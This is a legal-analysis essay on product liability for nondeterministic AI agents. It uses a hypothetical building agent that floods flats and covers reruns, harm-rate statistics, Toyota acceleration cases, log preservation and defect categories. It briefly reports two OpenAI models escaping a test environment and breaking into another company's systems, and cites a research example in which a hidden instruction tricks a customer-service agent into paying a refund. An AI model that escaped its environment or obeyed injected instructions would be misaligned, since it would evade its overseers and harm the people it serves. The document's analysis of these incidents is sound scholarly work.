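An engineer can replay a run by feeding the recorded model and tool outputs back through the software. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a "replay bundle" for this, which holds those outputs, the task, the starting state and the configuration. The replay shows each step that led to the flood, but the model generates no new outputs, so the replay doesn't show how likely the flood was.

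The alternative is to give the agent the same task again and let it choose its own actions. It often does something different, even at temperature zero, because server load and hardware affect the arithmetic. Exact repetition is possible under controlled conditions. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed repeated itself exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that accepts a seed with each request and gives repeatable answers even with random sampling, with an average slowdown of 34%. But the developer has to have chosen such a system before the harm occurred.

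The agent's environment is also hard to reproduce. If the engineer lets the agent contact the real valve, the valve may respond differently this time. If the engineer uses the recorded replies instead, the agent may make a request it did not make that night, for which there is no recorded reply. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle such requests.

A replay can also reach the same decision through different steps, which a comparison of final decisions alone would miss. In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, the agent chose to quarantine the record every time but called the tool for alerting a human only on the first run.

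Suppose the developer replays the neighbour's run once and the valve closes. An agent that leaves valves open in one run in 250 would produce this result 99.6% of the time, and an agent that never leaves them open would produce it every time. The replay is therefore almost no evidence for either side. It would be stronger evidence on a system built to repeat runs exactly, where a result that differed from the original would show that the record was incomplete or wrong, or that something had changed.

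If a replay floods the simulated flat, it proves that the agent can do this under those conditions. Engineers can then try to find the step where the run went wrong. Shah's method reruns the agent many times from each step of the recorded run and looks for the last step at which choosing again can still prevent the bad outcome. In his example, a hidden instruction in a message tricks a customer-service agent into paying a refund, and the harmful decision comes one step before the refund. He validated the method on small artificial models where he knew the answer, and his demonstrations used simulated tools, so its accuracy on real accidents is unknown.

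### How many reruns are enough

Measuring a low harm rate takes many runs. If each run has a 0.4% chance of causing a flood and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no flood in n runs is 0.996^n, which is about 30% for 300 runs. A developer could therefore test the agent 300 times and honestly report no floods, even though the agent floods 4,000 flats a year.

| Reruns | Chance of seeing no flood if the true rate is 0.4% | Highest true rate that a clean test leaves plausible |
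|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | 67% | 3% |
| 300 | 30% | 1% |
| 750 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.3% |

The last column gives the harm rate at which one test in twenty would still be clean. For tests of 100 runs or more, this rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. So an expert who reports 300 clean runs can say that the rate is probably below 1%, but that limit is two and a half times the true rate.

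If 40 of 10,000 reruns produce floods, the estimated rate is 0.4%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole test, is √(0.004 × 0.996 / 10,000), or about 0.06 percentage points. Adding and subtracting roughly twice that gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

Such a test may cost too much for a single claimant. If each rerun cost 50 cents, 10,000 would cost $5,000, the whole value of the neighbour's claim. An insurer that had paid for hundreds of floods would find the test worthwhile. The developer may already have the answer in its own test results or in reports from a million real runs a year, so its files may be the neighbour's cheapest source.

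### Disputes over the measured rate

The parties will first disagree about which runs count as the same task. Suppose that all the floods happen in the 5% of buildings with an old type of valve that is slow to report its position. The flood rate is 0.4% across all buildings but 8% in those with the old valve, or about four floods a year in each. The developer will quote 0.4% and a neighbour living below an old valve will quote 8%, and both are correct. The overall rate determines the total harm, but the higher rate better reflects the danger to this neighbour and what the developer could have learned by looking.

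An expert who searches the flooded buildings for a shared feature will probably find one, perhaps the colour of the boiler, and can then report a high rate of flooding for buildings that have it, even if it is irrelevant. A judge should give more weight to reruns done after the expert named the feature, because those could have proved the expert wrong.

The next disagreement will be about the test environment. Measuring the rate with real valves would risk flooding flats, so the valve will be simulated. If the simulated valve always responds at once, and the floods happen when a real one responds late, the test will miss the problem. If the simulated conditions are harsher than those in a real building, the test will overstate the rate. Records from real buildings avoid this difficulty but depend on people reporting the floods, and the developer may never hear about a leak that a caretaker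 stops in ten minutes.

The developer may also have changed the model since the flood. Reruns in June measure the June version, but the American Law Institute's rule applies to the product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. The June rate may be lower because the developer fixed the fault, or higher because an update introduced a new one. The property manager usually can't rerun the old version, so the neighbour's lawyer should ask the developer and the company that supplied its model, in writing and as soon as possible, to keep the version that ran that night.

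### The Toyota cases

American courts have dealt with a software fault that nobody could reproduce, in lawsuits over Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated on their own. The main federal ruling, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, was written by James Selna (2013), a judge in California, and concerned a crash in Georgia. In April 2009, Ida Starr St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car raced forward and the brakes did nothing. It crossed the school grounds and hit a tree, then a brick column. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal.

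Her estate's experts had studied the car's source code. In their opinion, bugs could corrupt the car's memory, which could stop some of the software's tasks from running, with unpredictable effects. They also pointed out that the signals from both accelerator sensors passed through a single chip, so one fault there could make two wrong readings agree. But none of them could identify the fault that had opened the throttle. One counted more than 16 million combinations of tasks that could fail, and the software kept no record of its failures.

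Toyota asked the judge to end the case because of this gap. Selna refused, holding that the estate's experts did not have to "test the untestable" and that Georgia law did not require a claimant to name the specific defect. Georgia courts already allowed indirect evidence of a manufacturing defect when direct evidence was missing through no fault of the claimant, and he predicted that the state's highest court would allow the same for this design claim. A clean record would have supported Toyota if the software had recorded its failures, but it recorded nothing, so the lack of evidence of a specific failure was "merely inconclusive". A jury could believe St. John's account of the pedals and infer a defect from it, so the design claim could go to trial. The failure-to-warn claim could also go to trial, because Toyota had received repeated complaints about unexpected acceleration.

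The ruling also limited what the experts could say. One expert had found a bug that he thought could open the throttle fully. He admitted that nobody had tested this, although it could be tested, and Selna excluded all testimony about it. Selna also barred the experts from telling the jury that software had caused the crash, because the link between the possible faults and this accident was too weak.

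This part of the ruling could hurt a claimant suing over an agent. Experts can't search a language model for bugs as they searched Toyota's code, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. But if they have access to an agent, they can run it thousands of times. A judge who followed Selna would probably expect them to, and might exclude an untested theory about slow valves. But Selna did accept imperfect tests. He admitted an expert's experiments on a Camry one model year newer with a deliberately sticky throttle, and left Toyota to challenge the differences before the jury.

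Later that month, an Oklahoma jury heard the software evidence in full in *Bookout v. Toyota*. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reports that this was the first of several hundred such cases in which a jury heard extensive expert testimony about the source code. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit in 2007 and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy highly critical of Toyota, reports that the software specialist Michael Barr had spent more than 20 months reading the code in a guarded room. He told the jury that the failure of one software task, which controlled the throttle and many of the safeguards, had more likely than not caused the crash. NASA engineers had earlier looked for such a fault without finding one, but Barr testified that they had too little time, lacked some of the code, and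 wrongly believed that the car had a certain protection against memory errors.

The jury also saw physical evidence. Bookout had pulled the parking brake, and one tyre had left a 150-foot skid mark. Her lawyer said the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, because they showed she was braking. The jurors awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", and Toyota settled before they could consider punitive damages. The skid marks couldn't identify the bug, but they helped to rule out the main explanation that would have cleared Toyota, as a good log would do for the flooded neighbour.

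Claimants in other cases did worse. Toyota (2013) announced on 10 October, three days after Selna's ruling, that a Los Angeles jury had rejected a claim that a 2006 Camry was defective because it lacked a system that lets the brake override the accelerator. In a later case against Kia, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee excluded part of the testimony of two experts who blamed electrical interference for a sudden acceleration. Selna also applied his own reading of Georgia law, which judges elsewhere need not follow.

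### When the logs are missing

Courts can penalise a party that loses or mishandles evidence, but usually only if the evidence once existed. In June 2012, in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Mktg. Sales Practices*, a federal court considered a complaint that Toyota had inspected a car's event data recorder without giving the claimants a chance to attend. The court found no proof that anyone had altered or deleted data. It refused to decide the case against Toyota as a punishment and instead ordered a cautionary instruction to the jury.

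Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has limited the penalties for losing electronic records. A federal judge can tell jurors to assume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. The rule covers records that a party should have preserved because it expected or faced a lawsuit. A developer that never logged the valve's replies, or that routinely deletes logs after 30 days and did so before anyone complained, would normally avoid these penalties. State courts have their own rules, some of them stricter.

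To close this gap, Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that whichever company controls the logging should have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and the state of the system. Missing or self-serving logs would be "evidence of defective design", and could justify assuming that complete logs would have hurt the company's case, or making the company disprove the claim. This goes further than Selna, who prevented Toyota from benefiting from its lack of records but did not count the lack against it. The argument for going further is that the developer decides what to record, while the neighbour has no say and can't reconstruct the run afterwards.

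Treating a missing log as a design defect doesn't establish causation, because the log's absence did not leave the valve open. The neighbour would still need to connect some other flaw to the flood. Yao's alternative of an adverse assumption seems better, because it avoids this problem by filling the gap in the evidence without changing the definition of a defect. It could still be harsh on a small company that lost its logs innocently, but a court could let the company offer other evidence, such as 10,000 reruns of the same version.

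Keeping everything can also expose sensitive information. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a tool for replaying agents' runs, warns that recordings may contain secrets or personal data. A building agent's log could include tenants' names, door codes and the hours when flats are empty. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacting the logs that go into incident reports, or sharing only the relevant, non-sensitive parts.

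Lawmakers have so far concentrated on the largest systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The draft text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to preserve a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and telemetry after an emergency order. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep forensic records, with civil penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations (Office of Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year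 from them. The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, but an agent that flushes pipes in blocks of flats probably isn't one. The developer of the building agent could therefore fall outside both, and the neighbour would depend on whatever the developer had chosen to record.

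## Deciding what kind of defect one bad run shows

Even if the log shows that the agent never sent the command to close the valve, and both sides accept the rate of 40 floods in 10,000 runs, they can still disagree about what kind of defect, if any, the agent had. The neighbour will call the failure a manufacturing defect, for which the developer pays however careful it was. The developer will say that the only proper question is whether the agent's design was good enough.

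Most of the money at stake depends on the kind of defect, especially for a careful developer. The interlock costs $6 million a year and prevents $15 million of damage, so a court that weighed the two would probably find an agent without it defective in design. Replacing the software check with the interlock would cost $4 million more and prevent a further $7.5 million of damage, so the court would probably find an agent with only the check defective too.

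| Design | Floods a year | Developer pays if each flood is a manufacturing defect | Developer pays if the question is design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as sold | 4,000 | $20 million | Up to $20 million |
| With software check | 2,500 | $12.5 million | Up to $12.5 million |
| With hardware interlock | 1,000 | $5 million | Nothing, unless a still better design was reasonable |

The amounts in the last column are marked "up to" because each neighbour must also prove that the better design would have prevented that particular flood. For the 1,000 neighbours flooded despite the interlock, the defect's label determines whether they recover $5,000 or nothing.

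### Whether the run departs from the intended design

The neighbour argues that a bad run is like a cracked bottle. A bottler may know that one bottle in 10,000 leaves the factory cracked, and may have good reason not to pay for more inspection, but it still has to compensate everyone whom a cracked bottle injures. Similarly, the developer meant the agent to shut the valve, and it did so in 9,960 runs in 10,000, but one of the other 40 harmed the neighbour living below.

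The comparison with the cracked bottle is weak because the bottle already differed from the rest of its crate when the bottler sold it. The agent that flooded the flat has exactly the same weights as the copies that flooded nobody, and it would probably shut the valve next week. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI malfunctions are probably not manufacturing defects. Courts generally use that term for a flaw in the making of a particular item, whereas a model's flaw is present in the whole product line. The neighbour could answer that a developer running the agent on its own servers supplies something new each week, and that this week's was bad. A court would then have to treat every run as a separate product, which seems a stretch when the customer rents one agent by the month.

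The neighbour also confuses a product's design with its purpose. Every carmaker intends its cars not to crash, but a crash does not prove a manufacturing defect. Ford wanted the truck axle in *Ledesma* to hold, but the Texas court still required a finding that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications.

The developer will reply that the agent worked as designed, because the design is the whole range of actions the model can take, each with its own probability. The developer chose random sampling, trained the model and released it, and the open valve fell within the range those choices produced. On this view, only a claim of defective design remains. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes current US law in much the same way. Errors caused by AI's inherent imperfection usually count as design defects, which courts judge by a standard of reasonableness, and a wrong output does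 not by itself make an agent defective.

The bottler could make the same reply as the developer. It knows how often its machinery cracks the glass, and could describe its design as "bottles, of which one in 10,000 is cracked". That defence fails because the bottler's drawings show a sound bottle. The developer has no equivalent drawing, since training produced the model's weights and no engineer wrote them. But no engineer decided that 40 runs in 10,000 should end with an open valve. The developer foresaw those runs, or could have, and tolerated them, which is not quite the same as intending them.

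A court can make some progress by looking for specifications more precise than "shut the valve". If the developer's release document set the model's temperature at zero but the software never sent the setting, as happened by accident in Khatchadourian's tests, the flooding run departed from the design in the ordinary sense. The same is true if a server loaded an out-of-date version of the model, or if a sensor was faulty, which is Herbosch's example of a manufacturing defect in an agent.

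This approach can also help some of the neighbours who were flooded despite the interlock. If the device jammed because the factory fitted the wrong spring, that is an ordinary manufacturing defect, and it doesn't matter how careful anyone was. If the device did what its drawings required, but the drawings made no allowance for a slow valve, the neighbour has only a design claim. A lawyer should therefore find out which part failed before arguing about the nature of AI.

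Specifications are less helpful when they concern the agent's results. An agent that shuts the valve in 99.6% of runs meets its specifications if the developer's document required at least 99.5%, and the flood falls within the permitted failures. If the document required 99.9%, every copy falls short, and the neighbour can argue that the agent departs from its specifications even though all copies are identical. A rule based only on the developer's documents would thus favour developers that set low targets.

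### Treating bad training as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch would draw the line elsewhere, noting that the label depends on what the "product" includes. On a broad view, an AI system includes the process that trained it, so the choice of training data is part of the design. On a narrow view, the product is only the finished set of numbers and operations that turns an input into an output, so training data is like a raw material and poor data is like contaminated steel. He thinks the better view probably depends on the circumstances, such as whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training, and he notes that no established case law treats training data this way.

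He favours the manufacturing label in many cases for an economic reason. Under the present rules, the victim or the deployer often bears the cost of an error, so the developer has too little reason to improve the agent. He would make developers strictly liable in general, except where the harm follows from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision or where the AI brings large benefits to outsiders. Classifying inadequate training, including poor training data, as a manufacturing defect would achieve much of this without a new statute.

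A flaw can be present in every copy and still be a manufacturing defect, because a factory that used contaminated steel all year would have departed from its drawings all year. Similarly, if a contractor preparing the building agent's training examples had marked 2,000 open valves as shut, contrary to the developer's instructions, the neighbour would have a good argument that the agent was not the one the developer meant to build.

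Most cases will be less clear. Herbosch says that incorrect data is only one source of error, and an agent trained on flawless data might still occasionally leave a valve open. The neighbour would need to connect the mislabelled examples to this run, even though the same examples shaped the 9,960 runs that went well. "Inadequate" training is harder still to judge, because it means comparing the data with a larger or better set that the developer could have used, not just with the facts. Deciding whether the developer should have used that set means weighing its cost against the floods it would prevent, which is the design question again. The proposal therefore works best for plain mistakes in the data, where strict liability would be least controversial.

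Herbosch also suggests applying the design rules more strictly, so that the alternative may be to use no AI if people already do the job another way. For the building agent, that alternative is a caretaker with a list of valves.

### The malfunction rule

Some claimants cannot say what was wrong with a product. If a new blender shatters in ordinary use, the fragments may not show whether the glass or the motor was at fault. In such a case, Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement allows but does not require a jury to infer, without proof of the specific flaw, that the product was defective when the seller sold or distributed it. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and the claimant must show that it did not result solely from something else, such as misuse or a bad repair.

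Many states have a rule like this, according to Ramakrishnan. Lawyers regard it as the product liability version of *res ipsa loquitur*, the negligence doctrine that an accident can itself be evidence of carelessness.

To use the rule, the neighbour would have to rule out a burst pipe, a jammed valve and a caretaker who reopened it, so the records of commands and valve positions would be important. The parties would also argue about how to describe the accident. Most floods in flats have nothing to do with defective products. But if the accident is described as software leaving a valve open after being ordered to shut it, when nothing prevented it from doing so, most people would call that a fault in the software.

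More fundamentally, the rule is for cases where evidence is missing, and in the valve case none is. Both sides know that the agent has left the valve open in 0.4% of runs since its release. They disagree about whether that tendency is a defect, and inferring that "some defect" caused the flood does not settle the point. If a court called every open valve a malfunction anyway, all 1,000 neighbours flooded despite the interlock could take their claims to a jury, and a rule about proof would have become something close to strict liability for bad runs. The rule better suits a case like the St. John Camry, where nobody could identify the fault. An agent whose logs are lost, and whose old version nobody can rerun, would be in much the same position.

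### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the Restatement's idea of a malfunction would make AI developers strictly liable for nearly every failure of a safety measure, and that this would discourage them from adopting such measures.

His argument begins with section 402A of the Second Restatement, which lawyers widely assume was meant to deal with manufacturing defects. The 1998 Restatement built on that assumption and defined a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and therefore from what the maker manifestly intended. Since almost all malfunctions of physical goods come from manufacturing defects, the 1998 Restatement treated a malfunction as a departure from the maker's intention too. Section 402A's older test, based on what consumers expected, seemed redundant as a result.

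This does little harm with physical goods, because makers specify how a part should behave. A carmaker intends an airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it does so and the passenger is hurt anyway, the airbag worked as intended and did not malfunction. But developers typically write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer then intends the safe outcome itself, so every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent counts as a malfunction. The developer is strictly liable even if it designed the system carefully and could not have avoided the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because the developer pays for falling short of perfection on the very dangers it tried to reduce.

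He proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A, building on historical work by the law professor Michael Green. In his account, the section rests on a warranty, a guarantee of how the product will perform, that arises in tort rather than contract. It protects people who bought nothing from the seller, the seller cannot disclaim it, and the claimant does not have to notify the seller. A product is then defective if its performance frustrates consumers' expectations, whether or not it matches its blueprint. For AI, the question becomes whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to remove all risk, so a single accident need not be a malfunction.

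The tax exists only if a developer that never states the goal faces less liability. In the valve example, the weekly order already tells the agent to shut everything off, so every flood departs from a stated goal with or without safeguards. If the developer is strictly liable for all of them, it pays $20 million a year without the interlock and $11 million with it ($6 million for the devices and $5 million for the remaining floods), so strict liability gives it a reason to make the safer choice.

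Suppose instead that the weekly order mentions only flushing the pipes. One developer adds no further instruction, and its agent causes 4,000 floods. A rival adds the standing instruction "never leave a valve open", which costs almost nothing and cuts the floods to 2,500. On Geistfeld's reading of the Restatement, the rival pays $12.5 million automatically, while the neighbours flooded by the first agent have to prove that a better design was available. If fewer than 2,500 of them succeed, the first developer pays less than its safer rival. That seems quite likely, because each claim is worth only $5,000 and requires hiring experts. The tax is therefore a serious problem only where design claims are expensive to prove.

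A court could depart from Geistfeld's solution in two ways, both of which would treat the two developers alike. It could hold that a written goal is a purpose and not a design, as it would for a carmaker that wanted its cars not to crash, and leave the neighbours of both agents with design claims. Or it could find that the first developer had the same intention, since no one who sells pipe-flushing software wants it to flood flats, and hold both developers strictly liable. To choose between the two, the court would have to decide whether neighbours or developers should bear the cost of unavoidable accidents, however it defined "malfunction".

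### Objections and a rival proposal

Consumer expectations are an awkward measure when the injured person is not the consumer. The developer can warn the property manager that about one run in 250 ends with an open valve. The property manager then expects some floods, which makes it harder to call any one of them a malfunction. But the neighbour downstairs never saw the warning and had no say in the purchase. Geistfeld's warranty lets the neighbour sue, which an ordinary contract would not, but it is doubtful whether that warranty also gives the neighbour a fair standard. Ramakrishnan counts the special focus on consumer interests among the drawbacks of product liability for AI.

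The problem is clearer in an earlier version of the theory, which Gregory Keating of the University of Southern California assessed in *Should the Expectations of Consumers Matter?* (2022), a review for the online journal Jotwell. In that version, a product malfunctions when it fails and consumers had clear and settled expectations of how it would perform. When consumers do not know how safe a product could be, the court asks what a well-informed consumer would want, and weighs costs and benefits from that consumer's point of view alone. This leaves out harm to others, so a well-informed property manager might reasonably prefer a cheaper agent even if it floods other people's flats.

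Keating himself raised different objections, though he found much of the theory persuasive, including its claim that product liability has deep roots in warranty. Well-informed consumers may want different amounts of safety, and if they do, asking what they would expect only reproduces the disagreement. A hospital and the owner of an empty warehouse would probably want very different things from a building agent. He also pointed to *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, about a sport utility vehicle whose high, narrow build suited it to rough ground but made it unstable on paved roads. The design passed the test that weighs risk against usefulness, because some buyers reasonably wanted to drive off-road. But it was less safe on the road than ordinary buyers legitimately expected, and Ford was liable. Keating doubted that Geistfeld's framework could handle a conflict between the two tests. Agents seem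 likely to produce more of these conflicts, since an agent can be useful on the whole and still fail in ways that nobody expects.

Ramakrishnan instead proposes putting the malfunction rule into negligence. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the claimant should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests defining such behaviour either as conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as theft, or as conduct that violates users' or third parties' clear expectations of safety. In a stronger version of the rule, the jury would have to find for the claimant unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care.

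One of his reasons is the shortage of independent experts. Many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the systems. He also considers the objection that an easier claim would give lawyers less reason to look for evidence of corporate misconduct. He replies that it is unfair to make a person with a good case bear extra cost for the public's benefit. Claimants would still look for such evidence, because it can increase damages.

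Leaving a valve open is careless but not criminal, so the neighbour would have to rely on the second definition. That definition includes the expectations of third parties, so the warning to the property manager would not defeat the claim. The claim would reach the jury, and the developer could cite the $6 million it spends on interlocks in its defence. The neighbour would probably win if the agent had no safeguard, but would probably lose if the flood happened despite the interlock. This is close to the result under the design rules, but the neighbour would have less to prove. The rule would also apply if a court decided that the agent was not a product.

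### Judging the system instead of the run

If one run can't show whether an agent is defective, a court might look at all of its runs together. Geistfeld, in earlier work on self-driving cars, and the German law professors Gerhard Wagner and Ruth Janal have suggested judging an AI system by its average performance rather than by individual failures. This suits cases about nondeterministic agents, where the evidence is likely to be mostly a harm rate. It also means that neighbours with the same kind of claim win or lose together, whichever weeks their floods happened.

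Whether an average failure rate shows a defect depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that human caretakers who do the same job forget the valve 100 times in 10,000, while the agent forgets it 40 times. A court that used people as the benchmark would find no defect, but a court that used a competing agent with a rate of 10 would probably find one. The human benchmark can also excuse a developer that ignored a cheap improvement. For example, the interlock might have cut the agent's rate from 40 to 10.

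The average also hides differences between buildings. If only the old, slow valves cause floods, the agent is better than the caretaker overall (0.4% against 1%) but eight times worse for people living below one (8%). A court should at least ask for the average over conditions like the neighbour's. It may also have to decide how to treat mistakes no caretaker would make, because the neighbour will find it hard to accept that a machine that ignored an obviously running tap was careful on average. EU law leaves room for that complaint because its test is the safety people are entitled to expect, which can be more than the statistics show the product to have.

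*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) examines the developer's choice of system type, which affects every run. It starts from an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a poor defendant's appeal and refused to pay him. The lawyer had admitted that CoCounsel, an AI research tool from Thomson Reuters, had invented quotations and misdescribed cases. Nobody brought Thomson Reuters into the proceedings.

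The proposed "Architectural Defect Doctrine" would make sellers of AI legal research tools strictly liable. Choosing a system that generates text at random for high-stakes legal research would be a design defect if there were a feasible alternative that never invents anything. A lawyer who failed to check the output would share the blame, but that would not excuse the seller. The proposal also includes claims for breach of warranty, based on the seller's marketing, and for failure to warn about known error rates.

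Despite the word "strict", this is a design claim, and its strength depends on the particular alternative proposed. Legal research has a plausible one, because a search engine that only displays passages from real judgments cannot invent a quotation. For flushing pipes, a simple timer could open and shut the valves every week, and even a neighbour flooded despite the interlock could argue that a timer should have been used instead. The argument is much weaker for an agent that has to answer tenants, book plumbers and deal with emergencies, because a timer cannot do that work.

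The doctrine also blames randomness too much, since a deterministic model can invent the same quotation every time. The search engine is safer because it returns only existing text, and the interlock is safer because it limits what the agent's mistakes can do. A court that adopted the doctrine would do better to ask whether the developer could have made the dangerous outcome impossible. In the CoCounsel case, the lawyer's loss was financial, so he would also face the economic loss rule, which may be why the proposal includes a warranty claim.

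### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which wrote the 1998 categories, has been working on its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* since October 2024. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are the reporters, the scholars who write the drafts. The advisers include judges, academics, trial lawyers, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Green and Wagner are also advisers, and Keating is listed as a participant.

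The project covers bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, so it would apply to a flooded flat but probably not to a lawyer's lost fee. The Institute chose to write Principles because there were too few decided cases to summarise in a Restatement. *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's account of an interview with Geistfeld, quotes him describing the aim as finding "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". He stressed that AI systems work probabilistically, and compared the problems ahead with those courts have met in cases about medicines, toxic substances and medical malpractice.

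The American Law Institute has not yet taken a position on what a bad run shows. According to the Institute, its advisers and a larger group of members met on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft, but only members and participants can read the drafts. The *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists the drafts approved at the annual meeting in May, and none are from the project. In articles that express their own views, the two reporters disagree about where a malfunction rule belongs. Geistfeld would keep it in product liability and measure it by consumers' expectations, while Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence.

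A neighbour who sues before the Institute decides should therefore plead a manufacturing defect, a design defect, a malfunction and negligence together. The lawyer should also make sure the jury answers a separate question on each, since the truck owner in *Ledesma* lost his award because a question was missing.

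## How courts have judged products that vary by nature

Until a court decides how to classify a bad run, lawyers on both sides will argue from older products that are inherently variable, meaning that their units or effects unavoidably differ. For example, a few bags of donated blood carry a virus, and a few patients react badly to an artificial hip that works well for most. Courts and legislatures have had to decide who bears the cost of the bad cases, and their answers differ from product to product. None of those answers binds a court hearing a case about an agent, so their value depends on how well the reasons behind them apply to agents.

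### Blood

Frances Cunningham sued a hospital near Chicago in strict liability for $50,000, alleging that blood she received as a patient there in May 1960 gave her serum hepatitis, a viral liver disease. The hospital argued that blood is not a product, that it had provided a service and sold nothing, and that no test could detect the virus in blood.

The Illinois Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 1970. Section 402A of the Second Restatement covers sellers of uncooked, unpackaged poisonous mushrooms, so the court saw no reason why untreated blood could not be a product too. It thought it unrealistic to claim that a hospital charging for blood does not sell it. Whether the hospital could have detected the virus was "of absolutely no moment", because strict liability applies even to a seller who has taken all possible care. The court compared the hospital to a seller of canned meat,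 who can't find a bad tin without opening it and making it unsaleable. The ruling allowed Cunningham's claim to continue, but she still had to prove her allegations.

More than 20,000 Americans had caught serum hepatitis in the previous five years, many of them from transfusions, according to TIME's *Medicine*. That count does not show how risky each transfusion was without the total number given.

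Most other authorities sided with the hospitals. Courts in New York and about ten other states had refused similar claims, often reasoning that patients go to hospital for treatment, not to buy blood. Some 25 legislatures had already protected blood suppliers by the time of the Illinois ruling, and an Illinois statute took effect in July 1971. Nearly every state now has such a "blood shield" statute, which typically classifies supplying blood as a service and leaves an infected patient with a claim in negligence. The 1998 Restatement also excludes human blood and tissue from its rules.

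Legislators passed these statutes mainly because they feared that strict liability would make blood scarce, and hospitals can't do without it. In *Strict Product Liability*, Oldham (1972) criticised the Illinois ruling on similar grounds, arguing that blood is an unavoidably unsafe product and that a hospital should escape liability if it could show that it and its supplier had taken reasonable care, for example in selecting healthy donors.

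The English courts reached the opposite result under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (Burton, 2001) concerned claims by 114 people infected with hepatitis C through transfusions, a figure given in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but at the time nobody could tell which bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. According to *Memo from Charles Lister to Lord Hunt* (Lister, 2001), which summarised the judgment for a government minister, Burton considered it irrelevant both that doctors knew of the risk and that suppliers could not avoid it.

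The suppliers also relied on the statutory defence for defects that scientific knowledge could not have revealed. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that Burton rejected this defence because the risk was already known, even though nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. On Burton's reasoning, the defence would also fail for the developer of the building agent, which knows that 40 runs in 10,000 end with an open valve but can't tell which ones. Telling the property managers about the rate would not help the developer, just as the doctors' knowledge of the risk did not help the suppliers.

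Burton's other main idea fits agents less well. He distinguished a "standard" product, which is and performs as the producer intends, from a "non-standard" one, which is different and less safe. According to All England Law Reports' *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the suppliers argued that infected blood was a standard product with an inherent risk, and an agent's developer would say the same about its model. Burton rejected that argument for blood. But an infected bag, like a cracked bottle, differs from the rest before anybody uses it, whereas the agent that flooded the flat did not differ from other copies beforehand. The neighbour could reply that Burton's definition also covers how a product performs.

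The American statutes offer the developer little support. They show that a legislature can protect a supplier when the public depends on a product and has no alternative, but a property manager who wants the pipes flushed can send a caretaker. Blood suppliers in 1960 also had no cheap device to put on every bag to stop the virus reaching the patient, while the building agent's developer can fit an interlock.

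### Food

In food cases, courts have had to decide whether an unwanted object in a meal is a mistake or part of the food. They first decided this with the foreign-natural test. In 1936, the California Supreme Court held that a restaurant was not liable for a piece of bone in a chicken pie, because bones are natural to chicken and diners should look out for them. On the same day, it held that a lunch counter could be liable for a piece of glass in a serving of chow mein.

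The test gives odd results when a kitchen appears to have removed the natural object. Many courts therefore moved to a reasonable-expectation test, under which a seller is liable for a harmful substance that a consumer would not reasonably expect, whether or not it is natural to an ingredient. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Jackson v. Nestle-Beich*, according to Open Casebook, and section 7 of the 1998 Restatement takes the same approach. According to a comment on section 7, it isn't clear whether a one-inch bone in a chicken enchilada is a manufacturing defect or an inherent part of the dish. Section 7 avoids this problem by relying on what a reasonable consumer would expect and treating an unexpected harmful ingredient as a manufacturing defect, with strict liability.

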